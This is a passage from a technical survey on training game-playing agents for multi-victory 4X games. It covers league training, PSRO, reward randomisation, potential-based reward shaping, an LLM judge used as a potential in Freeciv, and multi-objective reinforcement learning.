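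| Map | Independent training: original partner | Independent training: new partner | PSRO approximation: original partner | PSRO approximation: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| Small 3 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| Small 4 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |

On the largest map, independently trained agents lost 72% of their reward when they changed partners, compared with 15% for agents trained on a mixture. Training on a mixture usually slightly reduced the reward agents earned with their original partner. In a small version of poker, the PSRO methods exploited fixed opponents better than fictitious self-play did, but fictitious self-play eventually came closer to an equilibrium. A designer may have to choose between an agent that is hard to beat and one that takes full advantage of weak play.

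### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar is the largest test of these ideas. Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days, regularly saving frozen copies as extra opponents, and ended up with almost 900 players. The league contained three kinds of agent:

- Main agents learned to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat.
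- Main exploiters trained against the main agents alone, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all past players, to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

An exploiter that won with one surprising attack was useful even if it wasn't a good all-round player, because the main agents then had to learn to stop that attack. The researchers also periodically reset exploiters to a policy that imitated human players, so that the exploiters could look for a different weakness.

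To avoid wasting games on easy opponents, the main agents met each past player with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that player and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose a science player in the three-route example can meet past versions that play conquest, science and culture. Its chances of beating them are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With p = 1, it plays 47% of its games against conquest, 33% against science and 20% against culture. With p = 2, conquest's share rises to 59%.

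AlphaStar's training used human games to keep it from settling on one strategy too early. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized for straying too far from the imitation policy. In some games, it was also rewarded for following a strategy sampled from a human game, such as the first 20 units and buildings to produce. This gave it practice in strategies that it might otherwise have dropped.

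The researchers ran shorter experiments on one map to measure what each component contributed. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of games.

| Training method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
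| The same, with sampled human strategies | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters too | 1,824 |

Human games improved the agent far more than the exploiters did. Without human games, the agent was weaker than StarCraft II's "Very Easy" computer player, which scored 418. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, but DeepMind concluded that even a diverse league would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge.

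The experiments also showed that a rating alone can hide forgetting. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for an even mixture of self-play and prioritised past opponents. But when Vinyals and colleagues looked at each agent's worst result against its own past versions, the win rate averaged 46% for pure self-play and 71% for the mixture. The finished AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

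### Changing the reward to find other routes

Few 4X environments have close to 971,000 recorded games. An alternative is to change the reward temporarily, so that the agent learns a strategy it would otherwise miss. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each receives 4 if both choose the stag, and 1 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter receives 3 and the stag hunter loses 10.

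Hunting the stag is better only if the other hunter also hunts it with probability above 11/12, or about 92%. Two learners that start with random policies will rarely choose the stag that often, so they usually learn to hunt hares. Tang and colleagues proved that ordinary training finds the better equilibrium at most 16% of the time with these payoffs. If the lone stag hunter loses 100 instead of 10, the limit is about 2%.

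Their remedy, reward-randomised policy gradient, first writes the reward as a weighted sum of game events. It then trains a separate set of agents under each of several random weightings, tests the resulting policies under the true reward, and continues training the best of them under that reward. In the stag hunt, randomly chosen payoffs often make cooperation easy to learn. With ten random versions, the chance of finding the better equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%.

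Tang and colleagues also used Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, their method reached an average reward of 8.9, compared with 3.3 from training the same number of agents on the true reward. The best policy before the final training stage scored 6.0. After that stage, the policy hunted cooperatively and also let its partner eat parts of it, in a cycle that benefited both players.

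For Terra Nova, a designer could train agents with randomly weighted rewards for captured cities, tourism, shuttle parts and delegates, then fine-tune them all on a reward for winning. But the original method fine-tunes only the best candidate. To keep several routes, the designer would need to fine-tune at least one policy for each and save them all, perhaps as training opponents. Fine-tuning might still eliminate a route that is a poor way to win, which is acceptable if the agent has practised it enough for its results to be a fair test.

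Training against diverse opponents can also teach one agent to change its behaviour during a game. Tang and colleagues trained such an agent in Agar.io and switched its opponent halfway through each test game. When a competitive opponent became cooperative, the agent earned 2.5 in the second half, compared with 3.6 for a cooperation specialist and 1.1 for a competition specialist. When a cooperative opponent became competitive, the agent earned 0.7, compared with −0.2 for the cooperation specialist and 0.8 for the competition specialist. The agent had to infer the change from what it observed, as a 4X player must notice that a peaceful neighbour has begun to build an army.

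#### Switching between rewards

Reward randomisation needs a list of events that might lead to different strategies. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, developed a method that doesn't. It trains one policy on the true reward and saves it, then trains a second policy that must behave differently, and so on. For each new game, it calculates how unlikely the agent's actions would have been under every saved policy πⱼ:

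difference from πⱼ = −Σ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the action taken in state sₜ. If the difference from every saved policy reaches a threshold, the agent learns from the game's true reward. Otherwise, the method ignores that reward and instead rewards the agent for actions that the saved policies would seldom choose. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a game has 100 actions. If a saved policy would have chosen each of them with probability 0.9, the difference is about 11 and the game is too similar. If each had probability 0.3, the difference is about 120 and the true reward counts.

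Zhou and colleagues tested reward switching on two StarCraft II combat maps. On each map, it found four visibly different winning policies in four rounds, while the other methods found between one and three. In Monster-Hunt, a grid game in which two players can eat apples safely or risk hunting a monster together, ordinary training found only the apple strategy. Reward switching found several ways of hunting the monster, including the best one.

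Which strategies training finds depends partly on what counts as different. In Monster-Hunt, rewarding unusual actions alone wasn't enough to find the best strategy, so the researchers added a bonus for situations where the game's rewards were hard to predict from earlier policies. This problem would probably be worse in a 4X game, because an agent could make thousands of unusual moves with its workers and still win by conquest. But victory conditions make route diversity easier to measure, since the game records how each player won, whereas the researchers had to judge diversity by eye on the StarCraft II maps.

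### Later work on diverse opponents

Leagues and saved opponents remain common in work from 2025 and 2026. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training as versions of one general method that differ in how they choose opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of an agent's opponents from its own past versions and the rest from 20 fixed policies, including four that race purely for lap time. Opponents from self-play alone would have similar habits. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) makes use of a poker agent's tendency to cycle through strategies in training. The agent's past versions, including flawed ones, become opponents that it learns to exploit.

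Real-time strategy agents use similar methods. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* trains a learner against scripted opponents and a league that saves a copy of the learner every 200 updates. The league selects saved opponents using the same kind of prioritised matchmaking as AlphaStar.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation PSRO needs or make it easier to interpret. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play PSRO needs, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove game simulation from the method. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate policies as code. Training with less computation would help in 4X games, where a single match is long, but new methods such as *Global Policy-Space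 Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) still address the two-player case.

Training with more diverse partners doesn't always help. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) trained cooperative teams with a rotating set of partners that differed in design and training method, but these teams were not significantly better than independently trained agents at working with new partners. This may be because good play in that task suits almost any partner. Lanctot and colleagues similarly found that in a game of collecting apples, independently trained agents lost almost nothing by changing partners, because they didn't need to coordinate.

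A league may also be unsuitable if a designer wants every route, perhaps to make computer opponents more varied. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play searches for the most robust solutions, not for all the ways to beat an opponent. The paper's method searches for that variety, but so far it handles only two opposing sides.

### From StarCraft II to a game with several victories

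StarCraft II has only one victory condition, so an AlphaStar agent that switches from ground units to aircraft keeps the same goal and can still use much of what it learned about scouting and combat. A Terra Nova agent that switches from conquest to culture needs museums, artists and trade routes, and its skill at capturing cities no longer helps it win. An exploiter would therefore have more to learn before it could expose the main agent's neglect of culture.

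The number of players is a greater obstacle. In a two-player league with 900 saved players, an agent has 900 possible opponents. In a six-player game, it has about 4.9 trillion possible sets of five different opponents. AlphaStar's matchmaking also depends on the chance of beating a particular player, which becomes ambiguous in a six-player game because it varies with who the other four players are. An exploiter might find and exploit a real weakness in the main agent's defence but still lose to a third player whom nobody attacked.

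PSRO's table of results grows just as quickly. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and a million for six, or about 5,000 if the six seats are interchangeable. Lanctot and colleagues tested an approximation that avoids storing the full table. They warn that in games with more than two players, or with general-sum payoffs, training against an equilibrium can overfit to that equilibrium, and the approximation doesn't solve this problem.

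*Securing Equal Share* (2024) shows that self-play can settle on a worse action even in very small symmetric games with several players. In one game with more than one equilibrium, the opponents chose the first of two actions with probability 0.49 and the second with probability 0.51. The second was the better reply, and the paper's own algorithm always found it. Every version of self-play had a significant chance of settling on the first, with a negative average payoff.

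No one seems to have tested these remedies at full scale in a 4X game with several victory conditions. Among games with trained agents, 7 Wonders Duel comes closest, but it has two players and is much shorter. McInroe introduced Terra Nova without training results, and notes that 2011 work on Civilization II limited the game to a single victory condition. Qi and colleagues trained their Freeciv agent for score rather than victory. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* also trained its agent for score, and because the three built-in opponents didn't learn, the agent didn't face a moving target.

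## Can intermediate rewards be added without changing what counts as winning?

Leagues and varied opponents can keep several routes open, but the agent still learns slowly if its only reward arrives at the end of the game. Intermediate rewards can help without changing which policy is best, as long as they take a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified this form, now called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential, a function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to every position, and adds this amount to the reward for a move from state s to state s′:

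F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's discount factor. The potential could be the in-game score, the number of cities or any other quantity the designer can compute. The agent receives a reward when the potential rises and a penalty when it falls.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose a Terra Nova agent receives 0.1 for every city it captures and no penalty for losing one. It could capture a city, let the enemy retake it and capture it again, earning 0.1 each time without getting any closer to victory. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that early experiments with extra rewards had this problem because agents could gain reward by revisiting a rewarding area if there was no penalty for leaving it. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting its extra reward. With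 a potential of 0.1 per city held, losing a city subtracts the 0.1 that the agent earned by capturing it.

The same cancellation happens over a whole game. In a game of three moves without discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The factor γ in the formula makes the terms cancel under discounting too. For a game of N moves,

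shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀) + γ^N Φ(s_N)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, because the agent hasn't acted yet. If the last term is zero, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers games with random starts, where every policy's expected return falls by the average starting potential. Shaping also keeps the poor policies in the same order, so it meets the strict requirement that Skalse and Abate prefer.

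*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, single moves around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. If the potential stays at −10 and γ is 0.99, each move earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. If the moves continue forever, the discounted total of these rewards is 10, which is −Φ(s₀), and every other policy receives the same total.

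Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other kind of added reward can make the wrong policy best in some environment. A designer who understood Freeciv perfectly might find other harmless bonuses, but would have to check each one against the game's rules.

### Why every ending needs a potential of zero

The last term, γ^N Φ(s_N), matters in 4X games because they can end in several ways. Grześ gives an example with two endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The first yields 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

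Suppose a designer uses a player's share of the total score as the potential, with a reward of 1 for winning and no discounting. A conquest policy wins 50% of its games and finishes with an average score share of 0.5. A science policy wins 60% and finishes with an average share of 0.2. If the potential keeps its value at the end of the game, the expected return is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for conquest and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for science, before subtracting the same starting potential from both. The shaped reward therefore favors conquest, even though science wins more often.

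Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero whenever a game ends. The shaping reward on the final move then cancels the potential the agent has built up. An agent that wins from a position with a potential of 0.6 receives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for its last move, and one that loses from there receives −0.6. The last move still needs a shaping reward, because otherwise the potential of the second-to-last position would remain in the total. Without discounting, any potential would work if it were the same at every ending, but a positive constant would favour short games once rewards are discounted, so zero is the safe choice.

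The rule also applies when training cuts a game short. CivRealm's training episodes lasted 125 steps, usually too few for anyone to win. If a designer added a potential and didn't reset it at step 125, the agent would learn to reach that step with the highest potential it could. If the designer did reset it, and the only true reward was for winning, almost every game would return the same total, leaving the agent next to nothing to learn from.

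A reward equal to the change in score, as in the earlier example of founding a city, looks like potential-based shaping but doesn't subtract the final score when the game ends. Without discounting, its total over a game is the final score minus the starting score. It therefore trains the agent to finish with a high score, whether or not it wins.

### What shaping can still change

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed of learning still depends on the potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard learning methods, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it that starts with the potential as its value estimates. The potential is therefore in effect a first guess at the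 value function, so a good one saves time, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

According to Grześ, earlier work identified the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected return from each position, as the best potential. With this potential, an agent does not need to look ahead, because the best move earns zero on average and every worse move earns less. A bad potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but a large neural network might never find that policy in the time available.

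When several agents learn at once, there is no single best policy to preserve, but Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that shaping preserves the game's equilibria. If the other players' policies are fixed, shaping changes all of a player's returns by the same amount, so that player's best reply stays the same. An equilibrium consists of best replies, so shaping neither creates nor removes equilibria. Grześ mentions a separate proof in which each player can have its own potential, as players on different routes to victory probably would.

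Shaping can, however, change which equilibrium the agents reach. In Devlin and Kudenko's test game, the first player chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky branch, which gives 10 if both players then choose the same action and −10 if they don't. The game's equilibria are taking the safe branch and matching actions on the risky one. Without shaping, the learners settled on matching 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%.

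A potential that favoured mismatching lowered the figure to 0%, but the agents settled on the safe branch and did not learn to mismatch. They did learn to mismatch when given a similar bonus that wasn't potential-based, and lost 10 per game in true reward. Grześ later showed that a large potential on the mismatched outcome creates a new equilibrium if the game ends there and the potential isn't reset to zero.

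A potential that rises with captured cities could lead six Terra Nova agents to an equilibrium full of wars even when a more peaceful one exists. The theorem would still hold, since no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

### Rewards weighted by hand

Some of the strongest game-playing agents learned from rewards without this guarantee. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which controls a team of five heroes. They modelled its reward loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that the guarantees don't apply. For example, a hero earned a reward for gaining gold and kept it after spending or losing the gold. The main weights were:

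| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Win the game | 5 | Every hero |
| Destroy a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Destroy a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero |
| Gain 1,000 gold | 6 | One hero |
| Gain 1,000 experience points | 2 | One hero |
| Die | −1 | One hero |
| Kill an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

The penalty for a kill only reduces a large total reward, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience. The researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so destroying a barracks, nominally worth more than winning, was worth about 1.3 after 30 minutes. They did this because heroes grow much stronger during a game, and the larger rewards late in the game would otherwise have dominated training.

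Berner and colleagues also subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, which made the rewards zero-sum. Subtracting the average reward of a player's five rivals could work the same way in a six-player game. If two players make a trade worth 10 to each, each trader receives 10 − 10/5 = 8 and each of the other four players receives −4. If a deal is worth 10 to one player and 60 to its partner, the first player receives 10 − 60/5 = −2 and should refuse, which agrees with the earlier model of trade. But the subtraction treats all five rivals alike, even if one is a turn away from winning.

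A third adjustment, called team spirit, set how much the heroes shared:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

If one hero earns 10 and the others earn nothing, then at τ = 0 that hero keeps all 10, at τ = 0.3 it receives 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6, and at τ = 1 all five receive 2 each. Full sharing matches the team's real goal but makes it harder to tell whose action earned a reward. Lower values of τ gave the heroes clearer feedback early in training. In Freeciv or Terra Nova, where alliances form and break up during play, the designer would also need a rule for when sharing starts and stops.

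The team chose its rewards at the start, based on its knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. OpenAI Five beat the world champions and won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed all the intermediate rewards. The agent learned much more slowly and played the early game worse, but it reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a scripted player and 254 for the version that beat the champions. An agent rewarded only for winning can therefore learn a fair amount, even in games of about 20,000 steps.

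OpenAI Five's reward weights are all set for a single victory condition. A designer who copied the approach for Terra Nova would also have to weigh progress toward one victory condition against progress toward another, for example by deciding how many delegates are worth as much as a captured capital.

AlphaStar's bonus for following openings from human games had a different purpose. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey of the field, human experience was most useful at the start, when combat gives little feedback. Such a bonus changes the goal, because an agent might earn more by completing the planned buildings than by stopping to defend itself. AlphaStar's rating still rose with the bonus, so the benefit of the extra practice seems to have outweighed the distortion.

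### A judge trained on replayed games

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, which measured the scoreboard traps, also tried to build a better intermediate reward for Freeciv. The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters as a judge that predicts, from descriptions of two positions, which will lead to the higher final score. They trained it on 10,800 pairs, using the average final scores from eight replays of each saved position and results from their agent's own games.

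The judge was right on 77.5% of traps from games it hadn't seen and on 88% of other pairs, so it had not simply learned to reverse the scores. It got 69% of traps right when the researchers hid every score, but only 11% when it could see nothing except the scores. Under Freeciv's classic rules, which were not in its training data, its accuracy on traps fell to 59%.

The source of the training labels also mattered. With a smaller training set, a judge trained on labels from replayed outcomes got 61% of traps right, while one trained on labels from the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol for the same pairs got 39%.

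#### From comparisons to a potential

The method turns comparisons into a potential by comparing each position with four reference positions that come from nearby turns and have known final scores. Suppose those scores are 7, 15, 24 and 33, and the judge gives the new position respective chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of doing better. The average chance is 0.6, so the potential is the value 60% of the way up the list of scores, or about 22.

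After every four updates, the researchers tried to replace the reference positions with ones from recent games. They kept the new set only if the resulting potential still ranked other recent games reasonably well. A changing potential isn't a problem in itself. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) addresses this case, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on its result to keep improving its potential throughout training. But the choice of references mattered in one Freeciv run, where a set with a wider range of scores turned a slight decline in training performance into a slight improvement.

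The agent learns from an advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's usual play. Training makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Without discounting, the advantage of the action at decision t is

Aₜ = [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + λ[Φ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + … + λ^(T−t) [R − Φ(s_T)]

Here s_T is the last position and R is the real final score. The last term replaces the judge's final estimate with R, as Grześ's rule requires. The researchers set λ (lambda) to 0.9, which reduces the weight of later changes.

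If λ is 1, all the potentials except the first cancel, leaving

Aₜ = R − Φ(sₜ)

The judge then serves only as a baseline. It sets the final score that the agent should expect from sₜ, and this number doesn't depend on which action the agent takes there. A good baseline makes training less noisy without favouring any action. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) analyses this formula and describes λ as an extra discount on the shaped rewards. It shows that when λ is 1, even a badly wrong potential doesn't bias training. When λ is lower, an inaccurate potential can push the policy in the wrong direction. The judge can therefore influence which actions training favours only when λ is below 1, where its mistakes can also influence them.

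Suppose an agent founds a city and the potential rises from 20 to 24. Thirty decisions later it carelessly loses its capital, and it finishes with a score of 12. With λ = 1, the advantage of founding the city is 12 − 20 = −8, so training discourages a good decision because of a later blunder. With λ = 0.9, the advantage is 4 − 0.9³⁰ × 12, or about 3.5. This is an improvement if the judge valued the city correctly, but if it didn't, the final score does little to correct the mistake. At one decision per turn, the final term has a weight of about 0.0002 when 80 turns remain.

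#### Results

The agent was a language model with 8 billion parameters. It trained in the same four phases as the agents rewarded for the current or final score, playing 768 games in each, and the researchers tested it on 45 new games. The judge helped most in the phase with 80 turns left, where it raised the average final score by 8.94 points, compared with 5.04 for the end-of-game reward and 0.83 for the current score. It also did best in each of the three training runs. In the two shorter phases, the judge raised the score by 0.62 and 3.61 points, less than the better of the simpler rewards each time.

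The gain of 8.94 may overstate the judge's benefit, because each agent began the phase where its own earlier training had left it. In the judge's best run, the agent gained 11.6 points, but part of that was catching up, since it had learned almost nothing in the two earlier phases. It finished the phase at 52.4, the lowest score of any agent trained on a single reward. The others reached up to 60.2.

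For full games, the researchers also tested hybrids that began each game with one of the simpler rewards and switched gradually to the judge around turn 35, with the judge's weight rising from about 5% on turn 20 to about 95% on turn 50. They delayed the switch because the judge ranked early positions badly. Between turns 10 and 29, the rank correlation between its potential and the final score was about 0.1, compared with 0.35 for the current score. The judge's correlation rose to between 0.54 and 0.60 by turns 50 to 69.

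| Reward in the full-game phase | Average gain | Gain in each run | Final score | Games eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 4.87 | 5.8, 6.3, 2.5 | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| End of game | 2.87 | 4.3, 4.6, −0.3 | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Judge | 2.77 | 5.1, 2.6, 0.6 | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Current score, then judge | 5.21 | 6.2, 5.5, 3.9 | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| End of game, then judge | 5.15 | 7.2, 5.2, 3.1 | 23.35 | 4.0% |

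The hybrids gained the most, but the best hybrid's final score of 23.35 was barely higher than the 23.29 from training on the current score. The larger gains did not produce much higher final scores because the agents started this phase from different checkpoints. Both hybrids started from the agents that the judge had trained, while training on each of the other two rewards continued from agents already trained on that reward. Subtracting the gain from the final score suggests that the end-of-game agents started at about 20.3 and the others between 17 and 19.

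The same subtraction gives a rough idea of the noise. The judge and the two hybrids started from the same agents, so their implied starting scores should be equal, but they range from 17.2 to 18.5. A difference of 0.06 points in the final score is well within that noise. All five trained agents did far better than the untrained model (7.4) and the best prompting-only agent (13.2).

The fairest comparison is between the hybrids and the judge alone, since all three started from the same agents. Both hybrids gained more than the judge alone in every run, by about 2.4 points on average. Using the judge first and the end-of-game reward later produced a gain of only 1.76 over two runs. These results support using the judge after the opening, but they don't show that it produces a stronger player than the score does.

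### Would the chance of winning make a better potential?

The Freeciv judge predicted final scores, so even a perfect version would not have shown the agent which route was most likely to win. The chance of winning by any route would be a better potential. If a win earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the optimal value function is the best achievable chance of winning, so a perfect estimate of that chance would be the best possible potential.

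Such a potential would also remove the need to choose a separate reward for each kind of progress. Suppose a Terra Nova player with half a spaceship and a small army has a 30% chance of winning. Finishing three more shuttle parts would raise this to 55%, and capturing three cities would raise it to 35%, so the player would receive 0.25 for the parts or 0.05 for the cities. For a player with a large army and no spaceship, the cities might earn the larger reward. If somebody always wins, the players' chances add up to 1, so the designer wouldn't need to subtract the rivals' rewards either.

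OpenAI Five included an estimator of this kind. In the first game against the world champions, its estimate fell at about five minutes, when the team unexpectedly lost several heroes, and reached 95% at about 18 minutes. Berner and colleagues used the estimator to study games and choose heroes before a match, not as a reward. It gave the hero Earthshaker a low value, contrary to common human opinion, because the agent had trouble aiming one of the hero's skills. The estimator predicted how OpenAI Five would do with Earthshaker, and a better player might have won more often with the same hero.

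In a 4X game, the same effect could keep an agent from learning one of the ways to win. If an agent has never completed a spaceship, an estimator trained on its games will assign almost no value to shuttle parts, so the agent will get almost no reward for building them and won't practice doing so. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential, so it seems vulnerable to this problem. An estimator trained on other players' games, such as those Chen and colleagues built for Civilization V, could still assign value to progress toward a science victory, but a policy trained against an estimator can learn to exploit its mistakes.

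Chen and colleagues' logistic regression, for example, gives science output a negative weight. Errors like this cancel over a whole game if the potential is zero at the end. With λ at 0.9, though, an action's advantage depends mostly on the next few dozen decisions, and the errors may not cancel in that time. A designer could retrain the estimator on the agent's latest games and raise λ towards 1 during training, so that errors in the potential matter less.

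The rule that the estimate resets to zero when the game ends is easy to overlook here, because skipping it would only double the reward for winning if the estimator were perfect, giving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A real estimator might give 0.9 just after a conquest victory and 0.4 just after a surprise science victory. Without the reset, a conquest would then be worth 1.9 and a science victory 1.4.

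Replaying saved positions could provide data on every route, but measuring the chance of winning from a position takes many more replays than seems practical. If a player's true chance is one in six, eight replays give an estimate with a standard error of 0.13, and reducing the error to 0.02 takes about 350 replays. The players who finish the games must also be able to win by every route, or a position in which a player has built most of a spaceship will look almost worthless.

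## What do multi-objective methods add?

The rewards in the previous sections all reach the agent as a single number, even when a designer has built them from several parts. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the parts separate by giving the agent a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. In Terra Nova, the first number might measure progress towards conquest and the second progress towards a science victory. An agent would then receive (0.2, 0) for sacking one of five rival capitals and about (0, 0.08) for completing one of the twelve steps to a science victory. Adding up each number over a game gives a vector return, such as (0.4, 0.75).

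*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard vocabulary. One return vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so (0.6, 0.75) dominates (0.4, 0.75). The Pareto front contains the policies that no other policy dominates. Two policies with returns of (0.4, 0.75) and (0.8, 0.25) can both be on it, because each is better on one objective. Choosing between them requires a utility function, u, which turns each vector into one number. This is called scalarisation, and its simplest form is a weighted sum.

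### Averaging before or after applying the utility function

A policy's return varies from game to game, so a designer has to decide whether to average first or apply the utility function first:

utility of the expected return = u(average return)

expected utility of the return = average of u(return)

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, the commuter can be late on some days and early on others, so only the average journey time matters and the first measure is suitable. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately and the second measure is suitable. The two measures always agree when the objectives are combined in a weighted sum.

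A utility function u can be applied to a policy's average outcome, or to each game's outcome before averaging, and the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a player wins when progress on either of two routes reaches 1, so u is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. One policy finishes half its games at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), while another finishes every game at (0.5, 0.5). Both average (0.5, 0.5), where u is 0, but the first policy wins every game and the second wins none.

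| Policy | Average return | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes one route in each game | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Half completes both routes in each game | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

The first policy always wins and the second never does, but their average returns are identical. A player who needs to win this game therefore wants to maximize the expected utility of the return. The utility of the expected return suits a designer who cares about results over many games, such as one who wants a computer opponent to win at least 20% of its games by conquest and at least 20% by science.

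### Two failures of the weighted sum

Suppose an agent can choose among three plans that would end at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) if nobody interfered. Victory still requires 1 on either route. The table also includes a weaker balanced plan, (0.4, 0.4).

| Plan | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Wins if nobody interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
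| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |

With equal weights, the agent chooses (0.6, 0.6) and never wins. If the weights add up to 1, the same happens whenever the weight on conquest is between 0.4 and 0.6. More lopsided weights lead to a winning plan, but only because the designer has in effect chosen the route in advance.

If (0.4, 0.4) replaces (0.6, 0.6), the new plan scores 0.4 whatever the weights, while the better of the two specialised plans always scores at least 0.5. No weights can therefore select (0.4, 0.4), even though it is on the Pareto front because neither of the other plans dominates it. It may still be a good position to hold in the middle of a game. If some rivals can stop a conquest and others can stop a spaceship, a player with moderate progress on both routes can wait to see which kind of rival it faces, like the player in the earlier scouting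 example.

Randomising solves the second problem only for average returns. Tossing a coin to choose between the specialised plans gives an average return of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4). Hayes and colleagues explain that, if policies may randomise, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums can find are enough to cover the whole Pareto front. In any single game, however, the player still follows one route and lacks the flexibility that made (0.4, 0.4) attractive.

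### Trade-offs and alternatives

Researchers developed multi-objective methods for goals that people want to balance. Hayes and colleagues give the examples of a reservoir, whose operators must store water for farmers without flooding the shore, and a wind farm, where producing more power wears out the turbines faster. A compromise is useful in both cases, and even half the irrigation supply still waters some fields. Routes to victory, however, are alternatives. A player needs to complete only one, and partial progress, such as a half-built spaceship, does not win the game.

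Andrews and colleagues write that the six victory conditions of Civilization VI require agents to balance competing priorities with limited resources. That fairly describes how a city divides its production, but the player doesn't want a balanced set of victories at the end. Other goals in strategy games do require balance. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) gives the example of achieving a military objective while limiting casualties and economic cost.

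Standard measures of success also favour compromise. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a collection of multi-objective test environments, uses hypervolume to compare sets of policies. With two objectives, this is the area between a poor reference point and the policies' returns. If the reference point is (0, 0), the plan (1, 0) covers a rectangle of width 1 and height 0, so it scores 0. The plan (0, 1) also scores 0, while (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.36, even though it is the only one of the three that never wins.

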